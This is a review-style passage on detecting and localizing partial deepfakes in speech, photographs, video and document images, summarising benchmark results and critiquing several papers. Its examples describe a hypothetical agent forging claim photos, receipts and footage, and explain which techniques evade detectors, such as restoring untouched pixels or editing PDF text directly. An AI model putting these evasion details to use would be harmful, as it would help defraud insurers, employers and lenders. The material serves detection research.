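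### Locating edits by their boundaries

A localizer can judge each slice of a recording separately. It can also use the fact that fake slices usually occur together, with a join at each end. Ye, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary and Intra-Segment Learning for Partial Audio Deepfake Localization*, train a network to do both. For example, if a four-second recording is divided into 25 slices and slices 11 to 14 are fake, the joins are just before slice 11 and just after slice 14.

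1. A pre-trained speech model called WavLM converts the sound into features, and a further network relates them over time. The result is a vector h_t for each slice t.
2. The main classifier uses each vector to judge whether its slice is genuine or fake.
3. A boundary classifier works on the difference between neighbouring vectors, d_t = h_(t+1) − h_t. In the example, the correct answer is "boundary" for two of the 24 pairs, 10–11 and 14–15. Speech also changes from one sound to the next, so the network has to learn which changes mark a switch between genuine and fake.
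4. A segment classifier judges each continuous run of slices that share a label, here 1–10, 11–14 and 15–25. It leaves out the slices at the ends of each run, which may contain traces of the neighbouring material. It then takes the mean and standard deviation of the remaining vectors. For the fake run, it uses slices 12 and 13.
5. Another part of the training pulls the vectors within each run towards their mean, so that a fake run looks more uniform to the network.

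Training minimises a weighted sum of the errors:

L = L_frame + 0.2 L_segment + 0.5 L_compactness + L_boundary

The boundary and segment classifiers serve only to shape the vectors during training. On a new recording, the localizer uses only the classifier for individual slices.

On PartialSpoof, the method has an EER of 2.52% for 0.16-second slices, compared with 16.21% in 2021. The boundary and segment training accounts for only a small part of that improvement, since the same network reaches 2.86% without it.

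Ye and colleagues then tested the PartialSpoof-trained localizer on LlamaPartialSpoof, a newer collection with wording changed by a language model and speech from five other generators. Its EER of 37.10% was the lowest of the three methods they compared, but the boundary and segment training had lowered it by less than one point, from 37.84%.

The two tests used different slice lengths, 160 milliseconds for PartialSpoof and 20 for LlamaPartialSpoof, so the EERs are not strictly comparable. But this difference probably explains little of the rise. In *Split and Conquer Partial Deepfake Speech*, Rimon, Gal and Permuter (2026) scored one system on PartialSpoof at both lengths. Its EER was 5.29% at 160 milliseconds and 6.55% at 20.

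Their system uses boundaries more directly, by cutting the recording at each one it detects and judging each piece as a whole. When the researchers supplied the true boundaries, the EER for 20-millisecond slices fell from 6.55% to 2.78%, so more than half of the error came from cutting in the wrong places. For whole recordings, the EER was 0.58%. A reviewer could therefore trust this system more on whether a PartialSpoof recording contains fake speech than on which part is fake.

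Searching only for joins would miss a recording generated in one piece, as would any check for inconsistency within an item. Rimon and colleagues' method avoids this problem in principle, because its second stage would still judge the whole recording.

An editor can also avoid generated speech by taking a real "not" from one recording and inserting it into another by the same speaker. Every slice is then genuine, and He and colleagues warn that methods which judge whether each slice is authentic may find nothing. Methods that look for joins still have some evidence, unless the editor has hidden the joins. A third group of methods looks for inconsistencies between the inserted passage and the rest, such as differences in background noise, but researchers have mostly tested these on clips a few seconds long. In a recording of several hours, the genuine background may also change.

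Some of the edits in the ADD 2023 contest inserted genuine speech. The best F1 He and colleagues list for locating edits is 0.74 on ADD 2023, compared with 0.96 on PartialSpoof. The organisers of ADD 2023 also added noise and converted some files to other formats, so the genuine insertions may account for only part of the difference.

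## Photographs and videos altered in one region

In a photograph, the altered share is the fraction of the area that was changed. Suppose an agent preparing pictures for an insurance claim adds a dent to a car door in one of them. If the picture is 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and the dent fills a 200-by-200 square, the altered share is 4%. Generative editors usually make such a change by inpainting within a region that the user marks with a *mask*.

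Some tools paste only the new region into the original photo. Others regenerate the whole picture, so even the pixels outside the mask are new, although most of the scene looks the same. A neural codec similarly alters a whole recording when an editor changes one word. Whether a tool regenerates the whole picture affects many current detectors more than the edit itself does.

### Detection and the size of the edit

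Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Localized Deepfakes*, tested whether detectors built to catch wholesale fabrications also catch local edits. They trained three detectors only on genuine and fully generated images, then ran them on 337,272 inpainted images and 30,620 genuine ones. Each detector resizes the whole picture to a fixed input size and gives it a single score, without examining regions separately.

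All three were near chance when the mask covered less than 5% of the picture, and they improved substantially when it covered more than 20%. The best one, built on an image model called DINOv3, matched its performance on fully generated images once the mask covered about 65%. A detector built on the older DINOv2 needed more than 80%.

Dilution would produce a curve like this, but the editing tools may account for part of it, because the test images came from three existing collections in which the newest generators made the smallest edits.

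| Generator | Average mask size | AUROC of the DINOv3 detector |
|---|---|---|
| LaMa, BrushNet, PowerPaint, MAT | 56.4% | 0.88–0.90 |
| SDXL | 36.9% | 0.83 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 9.8% | 0.67 |
| Firefly and three versions of Flux.1 | 5.5% | 0.41–0.45 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tended to score the edited images as less suspicious than the genuine ones. Dilution alone would move the AUROC towards 0.5 but not below it, so something else about these generators or their source photos must have contributed. A cleaner experiment would vary the mask size with a single generator.

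In TGIF, one of the three collections, the DINOv3 detector had an AUROC of 0.96 on uncompressed pictures that Stable Diffusion 2 had regenerated in full, and 0.92 on those from SDXL. Its AUROC fell to 0.69 when the test also included edits pasted into the original photo. Across all the generators, however, regenerated pictures were harder to detect (0.60) than masked inpainting (0.71), even though Pandolfini and colleagues list regeneration among the cases their detectors handle reliably.

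The two findings are compatible because the regenerated and masked groups differ in more than the editing method. The regenerated group includes the Flux images, on which the detector failed. The masked group includes the LaMa and MAT images, whose masks cover more than half the picture on average. Regeneration therefore seems to leave an easily detected trace if the detector recognises the generator's output, but little useful trace otherwise.

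### Restoring the untouched pixels

Most current inpainting tools use *latent diffusion*. The encoder half of a network called an autoencoder compresses the photo into a much smaller grid of numbers. The model generates the new content on that grid, and the autoencoder's decoder converts the result back into pixels. The grid keeps shapes and colours but loses much of the fine random noise from the camera's sensor, so the decoded picture has less fine detail everywhere, including outside the region being edited.

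Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, found that 43% of the total pixel change in a standard inpainted image lies outside the edited region. To find out whether detectors rely on that part, they prepared three versions of each of 30,000 photos:

1. the genuine photo
2. the photo after standard inpainting
3. the inpainted photo with the original pixels copied back everywhere outside the mask

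The second and third versions contain identical generated content. The researchers saved all three versions as JPEGs so that file type could not distinguish them. About half the masks covered less than 5% of the picture.

They tested 14 detectors and two commercial services, Hive Moderation and Sightengine. Six of the results appear below.

| Detector | Accuracy, standard inpainting | Accuracy, surroundings restored | Share of edits caught, before and after |
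|---|---|---|---|
| Corvi2023 | 94.2% | 55.4% | 89.0% → 11.4% |
| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% | 97.9% → 19.5% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% | 97.5% → 64.9% |
| C2P-CLIP | 69.6% | 56.2% | 66.0% → 38.1% |
| Hive Moderation | 91.4% | 54.8% | 83.4% → 10.2% |
| Sightengine | 92.6% | 55.5% | 86.2% → 12.0% |

The services' accuracy was 55%, close to chance, because they passed nearly all the test images as genuine, including the edited ones, and half the images were genuine. Hive's published precision and recall imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.6% in both conditions. A company using Hive would see few false alarms and have no sign of the edits Hive was missing.

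Corvi2023 also appears, under the name DIMD, in Pandolfini and colleagues' comparison for regenerated pictures, where it has an AUROC of 1.00 on uncompressed images from Stable Diffusion 2. It is therefore almost perfect when the whole picture has been through the generator, but it misses nearly nine in ten edits when only the edited region has.

Ordinary image damage reduced accuracy much less. After blurring, JPEG compression or an added spot of light, Hive's accuracy stayed above 88% and Sightengine's stayed at about 70% or higher.

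Photoshop's Generative Fill and settings in two other widely used tools keep the original background. The detector Corvi2023 was 56.7% to 58.1% accurate on the unmodified output of these three tools. An agent that edits a photo with one of them will produce an image that many detectors fail to flag, even if the agent is not trying to evade detection.

### What the detectors respond to

Copying the original pixels back removes the autoencoder's trace from the surroundings but creates a seam where decoded pixels meet camera pixels. Perhaps the detectors failed because they were never trained on such hybrids. Nebioglu and colleagues tested this explanation with a factorial design, which switches each possible cause on and off separately. These are the results for Corvi2023.

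| Version of the picture | Generated content | Re-encoded surroundings | Seam | Flagged as fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine photo | no | no | no | 1% |
| Genuine photo passed through the autoencoder | no | yes | no | 91% |
| Inpainted photo with the original pixels put back inside the mask | no | yes | yes | 88% |
| Standard inpainting | yes | yes | no | 89% |
| Inpainting with the surroundings restored | yes | no | yes | 11% |
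| Inpainting by RePaint, which works directly on pixels | yes | no | no | 10% |

Removing all the generated content from a standard inpainted image lowers the flag rate by one point, from 89% to 88%. Keeping that content but restoring the surroundings lowers it by 78 points. The seam makes little difference, since one of the two versions with a seam has a flag rate of 88% and the other 11%. Softening the seam did not bring detection back either. (The researchers score all six versions as genuine, which is odd for the three that contain generated content, but the comparison between rows does not depend on it.)

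The photos in the second row contain nothing invented, yet Corvi2023 flags 91% of them, DDA 94% and C2P-CLIP 68%. If an agent sharpened genuine claim photos with a latent-diffusion tool, a detector of this kind could raise false alarms on most of them.

The researchers also traced most of the change in the surroundings to the autoencoder. They compared the frequency spectrum of the untouched area, which describes how much coarse and fine detail it has, before and after each stage of editing. Standard inpainting shifted the spectrum by 18.4 on their scale. Passing the photo through the autoencoder without any editing shifted it by 17.9, or 97.3% as much. Running the diffusion process as well, with the compressed photo held fixed, brought the shift to 18.2. The 97.3% applies to the physical change in the surroundings, not to the detectors' decisions, for which the factorial test is better evidence.

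The edited region itself contains evidence of editing. Corvi2023 was about 75% accurate when the researchers gave it only that region, whether or not they had restored the surroundings. Another detector, CLIP 10+, reached 87.5% on the edited region alone but only 65.8% on whole standard inpainted pictures. This drop is consistent with dilution, but a badly placed threshold probably contributed, because the detector's AUROC on whole pictures was 0.84.

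### The divergence argument

Nebioglu and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect that restored images are harder for any detector, including ones nobody has built yet. They measure how far edited images differ from genuine ones with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, D. It is zero when two sets of images have identical statistics, and it grows as the sets become easier to tell apart. The divergence splits into two parts:

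D(whole image) = D(surroundings) + D(edited region, given the surroundings)

Standard inpainting contributes to both parts. Restoring the original pixels around the patch makes the first part zero, because the surroundings are then genuine, but it may increase the second. A generated patch fits fairly well into surroundings that have passed through the same decoder, whereas it may stand out against raw camera pixels. A detector that compares each segment with its neighbours would look for this contrast.

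The total therefore falls only if restoration removes more evidence than it adds:

D(surroundings, standard) > D(region, restored) − D(region, standard)

The researchers present this as an assumption. When they checked it against their collection, it held for masks covering up to about 80% of the picture, a range that includes 99.0% of the images. With larger masks, almost nothing is left to restore, and the two versions are nearly the same.

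The divergence also limits accuracy. If half the images are genuine, no detector can be right more often than

1/2 + √(D/8)

The ceiling on accuracy is 60% when D is 0.08 and 75% when D is 0.5. Once D reaches 2, the ceiling is 100% and no longer limits accuracy. If the assumption holds, restoring the surroundings lowers the ceiling. This does not prove that the best achievable accuracy has fallen, because it may already have been well below the ceiling. The measured drop in the 16 systems is stronger evidence about present detectors than the theorem is about future ones.

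### Small edits with and without the trace

The small size of most of the masks is not enough to explain the drop. The evidence is the share of edited images caught by B-Free, a detector designed to handle inpainting.

| Share of the picture altered | Standard inpainting | Surroundings restored |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5% | 95% | 51% |
| 10–20% | 98% | 65% |
| 20–40% | 99.5% | 90% |
| Over 40% | 100% | 99% |

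Within each row, the masks are the same size and the generated pixels are identical, so the size of the edit can't explain why restoring the surroundings still lowers detection by 44 points in the smallest group. Size does matter once the trace in the surroundings is gone, when B-Free catches about half of the smallest edits and nearly all of the largest.

B-Free's 51% is better than chance, although Nebioglu and colleagues describe it as chance. The detector wrongly flags only about 2% of genuine photos, and flagging pictures at random at that rate would catch only about 2% of the edits. B-Free therefore finds evidence in many small edits, even when the surroundings are genuine. The near-chance results that Pandolfini and colleagues report below 5% apply to three detectors trained on complete fakes, not to detectors in general.

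### What retraining recovers

Adjusting a detector's threshold can recover some of the lost accuracy without retraining. Nebioglu and colleagues trained a detector on standard inpainting, using CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. Its accuracy on restored images was 59.8%, but its AUROC was 0.825, meaning that it usually scored edited pictures higher than genuine ones. Much of the problem was therefore a threshold set for a stronger trace. Training on restored images raised the accuracy to 75.3%, the best result among the four networks the researchers trained for the purpose. Thresholds accounted for less of the off-the-shelf detectors' poor accuracy. Corvi2023, for example, had an AUROC of 0.519 on restored images, close to the chance level of 0.5.

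Training on restored images lowers accuracy on standard inpainting, a drawback similar to that of training on partial fakes in speech. EfficientNet, a smaller network, was 95.2% accurate on standard inpainting and 56.7% accurate on restored images when trained only on standard inpainting. Training on an equal mixture of the two changed these figures to 88.8% and 68.1%. On restored images edited with FLUX.1, a model absent from the training data, the network trained on the mixture was only 57.8% accurate.

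Retraining B-Free on the equal mixture raised the share of small restored edits it caught from 56% to 64%, while its accuracy on standard inpainting fell only slightly, from 97.4% to 96.8%. Its accuracy on restored FLUX.1 images after retraining was 60.9%. It is unclear whether this was an improvement, because the paper gives the figure before retraining as 54.9% in one table and 78.2% in another.

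Labels that mark the edited region could help more, since they show which pixels the detector should learn from during training. In one experiment that comes close to testing this, researchers trained EfficientNet on crops of the edited region. It was 88.7% accurate on other crops, but on whole pictures its accuracy fell to 70.7% with standard inpainting and 59.5% with the surroundings restored. The model had learned from the labels to recognise generated content, but not to find a small patch of it in a large genuine photo.

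Running the crop-trained model on every part of a picture would again create many chances for a false alarm. If the model wrongly flags 11% of genuine crops and its errors are independent, searching 20 crops of a genuine photo would raise at least one false alarm about 90% of the time.

There is less evidence on localization itself. Nebioglu and colleagues mention localization-supervised training in their summary, but they describe training their four networks with one label per picture. They inferred the location from *saliency maps*, which estimate which parts of a picture most influenced the verdict. They scored each map by dividing the area it shares with the true mask by the total area the two cover. Training on restored images raised EfficientNet's score on such images only from 0.476 to 0.486. The researchers conclude that progress needs detectors with a different design, such as ones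 trained with a label for each patch. In speech, labels for every slice made localization much more accurate.

Localization methods have weaknesses too. *DiffFace-Edit* (2026), a collection of more than two million faces partly edited by six diffusion models, includes edits that evade detectors. Localizers that did well on conventional edits did significantly worse on these. Training on images with more numerous and varied edited regions made localization less accurate, so more labelled examples may not be enough. Removals were particularly hard to detect, as were deletions in speech.

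### Partial and complete fakes in video

The video study *FakeParts* compares partial and complete fakes using seven existing detectors, without retraining them. Its collection has more than 81,000 videos, including 44,000 partial fakes. The table gives the average fake score, from 0 to 1, that six of the detectors assigned to each kind of video.

| Detector | Genuine | Fully generated | All partial fakes | Object removed |
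|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGVDet | 0.155 | 0.344 | 0.144 | 0.074 |
| DeMamba | 0.191 | 0.380 | 0.173 | 0.089 |
| NPR | 0.038 | 0.560 | 0.108 | 0.264 |
| UnivFD | 0.052 | 0.075 | 0.195 | 0.337 |
| FatFormer | 0.008 | 0.164 | 0.294 | 0.213 |
| C2P-CLIP | 0.004 | 0.160 | 0.408 | 0.171 |

According to the paper's summary, partial fakes lower the accuracy of human viewers and degrade detectors similarly. The table supports the claim about detectors for only three of the seven tested. AIGVDet, DeMamba and NPR score partial fakes lower than complete ones, and the first two score them slightly below genuine videos. UnivFD, FatFormer and C2P-CLIP score partial fakes higher than complete ones. CNNDetection gives nearly everything a score of zero.

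The paper sometimes wrongly treats these average scores as catch rates. An average of 0.4 could mean that a detector scored 40% of the videos near 1 and the rest near 0, or that it scored every video around 0.4. The paper also subtracts the averages from each detector's published accuracy to get a "performance drop", but accuracy also counts genuine items correctly cleared, so the difference has no clear meaning. The text gives FatFormer and C2P-CLIP 36% and 39% on object removal, but in the table those figures belong to another category, and the object removal scores are 0.213 and 0.171.

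Face swaps account for much of C2P-CLIP's high average on partial fakes. It scored a perfect 1.000 on them and averaged about 0.25 on the other four categories, still above its 0.160 for complete fakes. The detector may have responded to the source of the clips rather than to the swaps, because the swapped videos were made from a separate collection of celebrity clips and have a lower resolution than the genuine videos listed in the benchmark.

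*FakeParts* attributes the split to what the detectors measure. Those that do better on partial fakes all build on CLIP, which captures the content of a scene, while the others depend more on fine pixel patterns or motion. This explanation is less convincing for C2P-CLIP, because the photo experiments show that it also responds strongly to low-level traces. It flagged 68% of genuine photos that had only been passed through an autoencoder, about the same as the 66% of standard inpainted images it flagged. The detectors were also trained on different data, and the comparison does not separate the effect of training data from that of design.

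The edits that the paper calls "partial" are not always small. In one category, a generator receives the first and last frames of a genuine video and creates the 21 frames between them, so 21 of the 23 frames (about 91%) are generated. Another category changes the colour of an animal. Object removal and face swapping are closer to local edits, but the paper does not establish how detection varies with the size of the edited area.

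Newer collections are broader. *FVBench* (2026) has more than 120,000 genuine, AI-edited and fully generated videos, with fakes from 42 generation and editing models. However, *Detecting Temporally Localized Manipulations in Authentic Video Streams* (2026) argues that existing datasets do not adequately cover genuine videos that are altered for a short segment and then continue as before. An agent that replaced three seconds of an hour of security footage would be making this kind of edit, and would alter less than 0.1% of the video.

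## Altered amounts, names and dates in document images

A changed digit usually takes up a much smaller share of a document image than an inpainted patch does of a photograph. Suppose an agent prepares an expense claim from an 800 by 2,000 pixel scan of a receipt. The receipt lists paint at 34.50, brushes at 12.80 and sandpaper at 6.20, then a subtotal of 53.50, 20% tax of 10.70 and a total of 64.20. The agent changes the price of the brushes to 42.80 by replacing one digit. If the digit measures 20 by 32 pixels, the edit covers 0.04% of the image.

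Some test collections include edits of this size. *VeriOrigin* (2026) draws 100 pages from AIForge-Doc, a set of financial documents and forms forged with AI, and reports that the altered fields cover between 0.02% and 5.3% of the page, with a median of 0.8%. However, documents are much more regular than photographs, because the same characters recur in the same font and the figures have to add up.

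### Checking the receipt as an image

Phones and scanners often save pictures as JPEGs. The format divides the picture into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and describes each block with 64 numbers, each measuring the strength of one pattern of light and dark. To save space, it divides each number C by a step size Q and stores only the rounded result, round(C/Q).

Suppose the scanner used a step of 5 for one pattern. When the agent opens the file, that pattern's strengths are all close to multiples of 5. Saving again with a step of 3 turns 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 into 0, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 10, so the values 1, 4, 6 and 9 hardly ever occur. A newly drawn digit "4" never went through the first save, so its blocks can take any value, including these rare ones. One rare value proves little, and the digit touches only 12 to 20 blocks, so a detector has little evidence to combine. Resizing the picture or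 compressing it heavily can remove even that evidence.

The agent could instead copy the "4" from 34.50, which would match the receipt's font and ink. The copied digit has been through the first save, but its old blocks line up with the new ones only if the agent moved it by a multiple of eight pixels both horizontally and vertically. A randomly placed copy would line up one time in 64. The receipt would also have two identical 4s, whereas two printed 4s normally differ in their specks and edges.

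A digit drawn by a program or an image generator has no identical copy elsewhere in the image, but its strokes may be too clean, or its noise may differ from that of the surrounding paper. These signs are weaker evidence than a duplicate because genuine receipts are irregular too. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people wrongly called real receipts and lists synthetic 51.3% of the time, and their reasons included creases, warping and poor alignment.

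### Checking the arithmetic

The three items now add up to 83.50, but the subtotal on the receipt is still 53.50. This blind check works no matter how well the agent drew the digit. It also narrows the search, since a difference of 30.00 suggests a changed tens digit in one of the items or in the subtotal.

To pass the check, the agent has to change the subtotal to 83.50, the tax to 16.70 and the total to 100.20. The image checks then have four altered fields to find instead of one, and the new total needs room for an extra digit.

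Names and dates cannot be checked against a total. If the agent changes 3 March to 8 March, the arithmetic is unaffected, so a blind check can use only the image and whatever else on the page depends on the date. A bank record showing a payment of 64.20 on 3 March would reveal a change to either the amount or the date.

### What the test sets contain

Three of the four main collections contain only local edits. *TextShield-R1* (Qu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduced the fourth, the Text Forensics Reasoning benchmark, which also covers ID-style cards and text in ordinary scenes, such as signs.

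| Test set | Genuine images | Forged images | Forgery method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocTamper | 0 | 170,000 | A program copies, splices or prints text into contracts, receipts, invoices and books |
| T-SROIE | 0 | 920 | SR-Net, a neural network from 2019, replaces characters on receipts |
| RTM | 3,000 | 6,000 | Professional editors copy, splice, insert or erase text |
| Text Forensics Reasoning | 45,514 | 45,971 | Ten methods, from manual copying to complete generation |

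Two of the sets have no genuine documents, so they cannot measure how often a detector would wrongly flag one. *ForensicHub* (Du, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cuts the pages into 512-by-512-pixel patches and treats each patch as a separate image. Its version of T-SROIE has 21,268 "real" patches, presumably the untouched pieces of forged receipts. Cutting up the page also makes the task easier, because the changed digit on the 800-by-2,000 receipt would fill 0.24% of a patch, six times its share of the whole page.

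### Why one set is easy and another hard

*Can We Build a Monolithic Model for Fake Image Detection?* (Du, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the *ForensicHub* results for detectors trained on a mixture of fakes. Six general-purpose networks have AUROCs between 0.884 and 0.994 on T-SROIE, but only 0.512 to 0.762 on RTM. The table shows three of these networks and FFDN, a detector designed for documents. The middle column gives results on OSTF, a set of scene-text images altered with eight AI text editors.

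| Detector | T-SROIE | OSTF | RTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 0.884 | 0.581 | 0.512 |
| ResNet | 0.951 | 0.681 | 0.662 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.994 | 0.849 | 0.762 |
| FFDN | 0.997 | 0.893 | 0.782 |

The same gap appears in localization. *Efficient Document Tampering Localization with Multi-Level Discrepancy Features and Unified DCT-Quantization Embedding* (Dhouib, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiffNet, a network that reaches a pixel-level F1 of 0.745 on T-SROIE but 0.173 on RTM after training on DocTamper. DiffNet combines the image with its JPEG compression data and applies filters whose weights sum to zero. These filters give no response where a feature is uniform and a strong one where the centre differs from its surroundings, which helps isolate a pasted digit.

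The size of the edits probably doesn't explain the gap, since T-SROIE's edits replace individual characters and are still easy to detect. SR-Net may leave clearer traces than human editors do, which could explain the gap, but AI editing in general does not. In Du, Ma and colleagues' own collection of document edits, their detector's AUROC was 0.629 on the AI-made edits and 0.876 on the others, while ResNet's was 0.536 and 0.865.

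A better explanation is that T-SROIE contains one kind of document, edited with one old tool that leaves systematic visual artifacts. A network can learn to spot these without being good at detecting forgery. EfficientNet probably did this, since it scored 0.884 on T-SROIE but between 0.48 and 0.62, close to guessing, on the ten other test sets in the comparison, which also cover faces and photographs.

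RTM's editors also hid their changes. Dhouib and colleagues show examples that DiffNet largely missed, in which someone edited text on a blank background and then retouched the area. The program that generated DocTamper's edits does not adapt its concealment to each page, so a network trained on DocTamper gets few examples of this kind.

Better training data helps somewhat. FFDN's F1 on RTM rose from 0.071 to 0.238 when it was trained on TDoc-2.8M, a larger and more varied synthetic set, and DiffNet scored 0.255 with the same training. FFDN's two scores come from tests that used different image sizes and ways of averaging F1, so part of the increase may come from these differences. For whole RTM documents, about half of DiffNet's flags were wrong (51% precision), and it missed 45% of the forgeries (55% recall). It did better on FindIt, a set of receipts that people forged in workshops with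 ordinary editing software, with 83% precision and 71% recall.

Unlike these blind checks, which work on unprepared pages, *VeriOrigin* describes a method that hides a watermark in the page before any forgery, then looks for where the mark is damaged. The method's F1 for locating altered fields in AIForge-Doc was 0.955, but fell to 0.319 after JPEG compression at quality 90, a fairly mild setting.

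### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in text. In principle, it could inspect the digit, read the receipt and add up the items. Published tests mostly measure how well such models recognise altered text.

Vidit, Korshunov and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Text Manipulation in Images using Vision Language Models*, used photographs of invented identity cards. A diffusion model had altered text on half of them. These are the F1 scores for identifying the altered cards.

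| Model | F1 on altered cards |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, high resolution | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o, low resolution | 0.50 |
| TruFor, high resolution | 0.72 |
| TruFor, low resolution | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 0.27 |
| SIDA | 0.01 |

TruFor is a conventional forgery detector, and SIDA is a vision-language model fine-tuned on manipulated images from social media. Judging by SIDA's score, training on altered objects and scenes doesn't seem to carry over to text. GPT-4o and TruFor both did much worse when the images were shrunk, as one would expect if the evidence lies in the edges of a few characters. GPT-4o also did better when the prompt described possible signs of tampering. However, the cards may have been fairly easy because most of the altered text had jagged edges.

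GPT-4o did much worse on the Text Forensics Reasoning benchmark, where it classified images as genuine, locally altered or wholly generated with 51.7% accuracy. About half the benchmark's images are genuine, so a model that always answered "genuine" would do almost as well. The locations GPT-4o gave for altered text had almost no overlap with the true regions.

Qu and colleagues trained a smaller model, TextShield-R1, specifically for this task. The model can often identify the suspicious text but is poor at locating it on the page. To correct this, a separate text-recognition program lists every piece of text on the page with its position, and the method replaces the model's box with the program's box for the matching text. This raised the average overlap with the region actually altered from 42.7% to 57.8%. The table compares the ordinary test images with three groups that differ from the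 training data.

| Test images | Correct category | Overlap with altered region |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 88.1% | 57.8% |
| New image sources and styles | 72.9% | 61.0% |
| New forgery tools | 88.8% | 68.3% |
| New languages | 85.5% | 40.6% |

Unfamiliar-looking documents mainly affected the verdict, and unfamiliar languages mainly affected localization. New forgery tools did not reduce performance, but those images may have been easier, since each row uses a different set of images. The same model read the altered text correctly in only 47.6% of cases on the ordinary test images, so a person would still need to look at the page before acting on the model's explanation. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

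### Wholly generated documents

*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Chinese press examined a false poster announcing an executive's appointment and a forged statement of a company's dissolution. The paper advises organizations to confirm such notices with the issuer rather than rely on logos, seals or reference numbers in the image.

The Text Forensics Reasoning benchmark includes both fabrications and local edits, but Qu and colleagues report only their combined accuracy, which doesn't show which kind is harder. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) test the same detectors on each kind separately in *Beyond Natural Images*. For the fabrications, they had a language model describe real documents and gave the descriptions to image generators. For the edits, they told image-editing models to change amounts, dates and key terms in photographed documents. A third group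 contains edits to born-digital documents, which were created as computer files and never photographed.

PROBE, the best of the nine existing detectors overall, had an average AUROC of 73.5% for fabrications and 75.0% for edits of photographed documents. B-Free averaged 72.4% on both. The averages cover different generators, but Seedream 4.5 and Nano-Banana-2 produced both kinds of fake, so their results allow a closer comparison. The figures in the table are also AUROCs, and the last row shows a detector that Fu and colleagues trained on document images.

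| Detector | Seedream, fabricated | Seedream, edited | Nano-Banana, fabricated | Nano-Banana, edited | Nano-Banana, born-digital edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-Free | 0.990 | 0.994 | 0.706 | 0.481 | 0.156 |
| DDA | 0.978 | 0.994 | 0.636 | 0.634 | 0.133 |
| PROBE | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.785 | 0.748 | 0.000 |
| Trained on documents | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.855 | 0.133 |

For photographed documents, the difficulty of detecting a fake depended far more on which generator was used than on whether it had changed a few words or made the whole page. Seedream's edits and fabricated pages were both easy to detect, while both kinds of fake from Nano-Banana were hard. B-Free was worse at detecting Nano-Banana's edits than its fabricated pages, but the detector trained on documents was better at detecting the edits.

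This is the closest comparison for documents, but it probably understates how hard it is to detect a small edit. Editing models that follow written instructions generally redraw the whole image, so the detectors may be responding to the redrawn paper around the amount, as many detectors respond to redrawn surroundings in photographs.

Fabricated documents are also harder to detect than fabricated photographs. Fu and colleagues regenerated 545 photographed documents and 545 ordinary photographs with the same models. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector DDA detected 73% of the regenerated photographs and 59% of the documents. Blank paper seems to be part of the reason. DDA detected 45% of the fakes from crops without text and 63% from crops dense with text, so large blank areas can weaken the evidence that a page is fabricated.

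On born-digital pages, PROBE's AUROC was 0.000, meaning that it rated practically every edited page as less suspicious than every genuine one. Reversing its scores would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the edited pages evidently differed from the genuine ones. The detectors were trained mostly on camera images and may have classed clean, computer-made pages as artificial.

### Documents edited as files

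Image models made those born-digital edits, but an agent can also change the file itself. A PDF bank statement normally stores its text as characters, each with a font and position, and a program draws the pixels only when someone opens or prints the file. If the agent changes 1,480 to 14,800 in the stored text, the program draws the new digits exactly as it draws the others.

Exporting the page as a fresh image then gives every character the same compression history. The result can be identical to the image of a genuine statement for 14,800, in which case no image detector can tell them apart. Evidence may remain in the file's internal structure, although a fresh export can discard that too. Without that evidence, the checker has to rely on contradictions in the content or on the issuer's record, such as a signed original.

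Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, tested whether people could spot such edits. AI coding agents used a PDF-editing tool to replace the name, address and account details in 47 genuine financial documents, producing 134 forged files for three fictitious loan applicants. The agents did not change the amounts, dates or balances. Three experienced reviewers, who did not know about the forgeries, each judged one applicant's files.

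In 14 of their 132 judgements, the reviewers raised a concern that traced back to a real edit. All 14 involved identifiers that disagreed, such as two versions of an account number. The reviewers also complained that seven savings statements looked cropped or had inconsistent backgrounds, but the genuine statements had the same layout and shading.

The reviewers reported a real sign of the edit in 9 of the 23 cases where a single file contradicted itself, and in 5 of the 78 where only a comparison between files would have exposed the problem. They found nothing in the 31 files with no contradiction. The editing tool had introduced the contradictions by accident, and the researchers knowingly left them in. The study is small and comes from Scam.ai, a company that sells fraud detection. It included no genuine files, so the reviewers' false-alarm rate is unknown.

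## What human listeners and viewers notice

The reviewers of the forged bank statements caught mismatched account numbers, which they could read and compare. Someone who hears a recording or looks at a photograph usually has no figures to compare and must judge from the sound or picture alone. Few studies have tested people on both partial and complete fakes, and their results differ on which kind is harder to notice.

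### Marking suspect stretches of speech

Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, tested the same listeners on partly and fully synthetic speech. They played 20 clips to 47 native English speakers in the United States. Five clips were authentic, five were fully synthetic, and ten mixed genuine speech with up to three synthetic sections. Every clip lasted more than ten seconds and had quiet background noise added. The listeners could replay a clip as often as they liked and marked any portion that sounded artificial, either by flagging a moment or by selecting a stretch.

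The researchers divided each clip into 0.2-second windows and widened each mark by 0.2 seconds on either side to allow for reaction time.

| Clips | Synthetic windows marked | Genuine windows marked | Clips classed correctly by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic | none to mark | 3.6% | 4 of 5 |
| Partly synthetic | 29.3% | 11.4% | 8 of 10 |
| Fully synthetic | 8.3% | none to mark | 0 of 5 |

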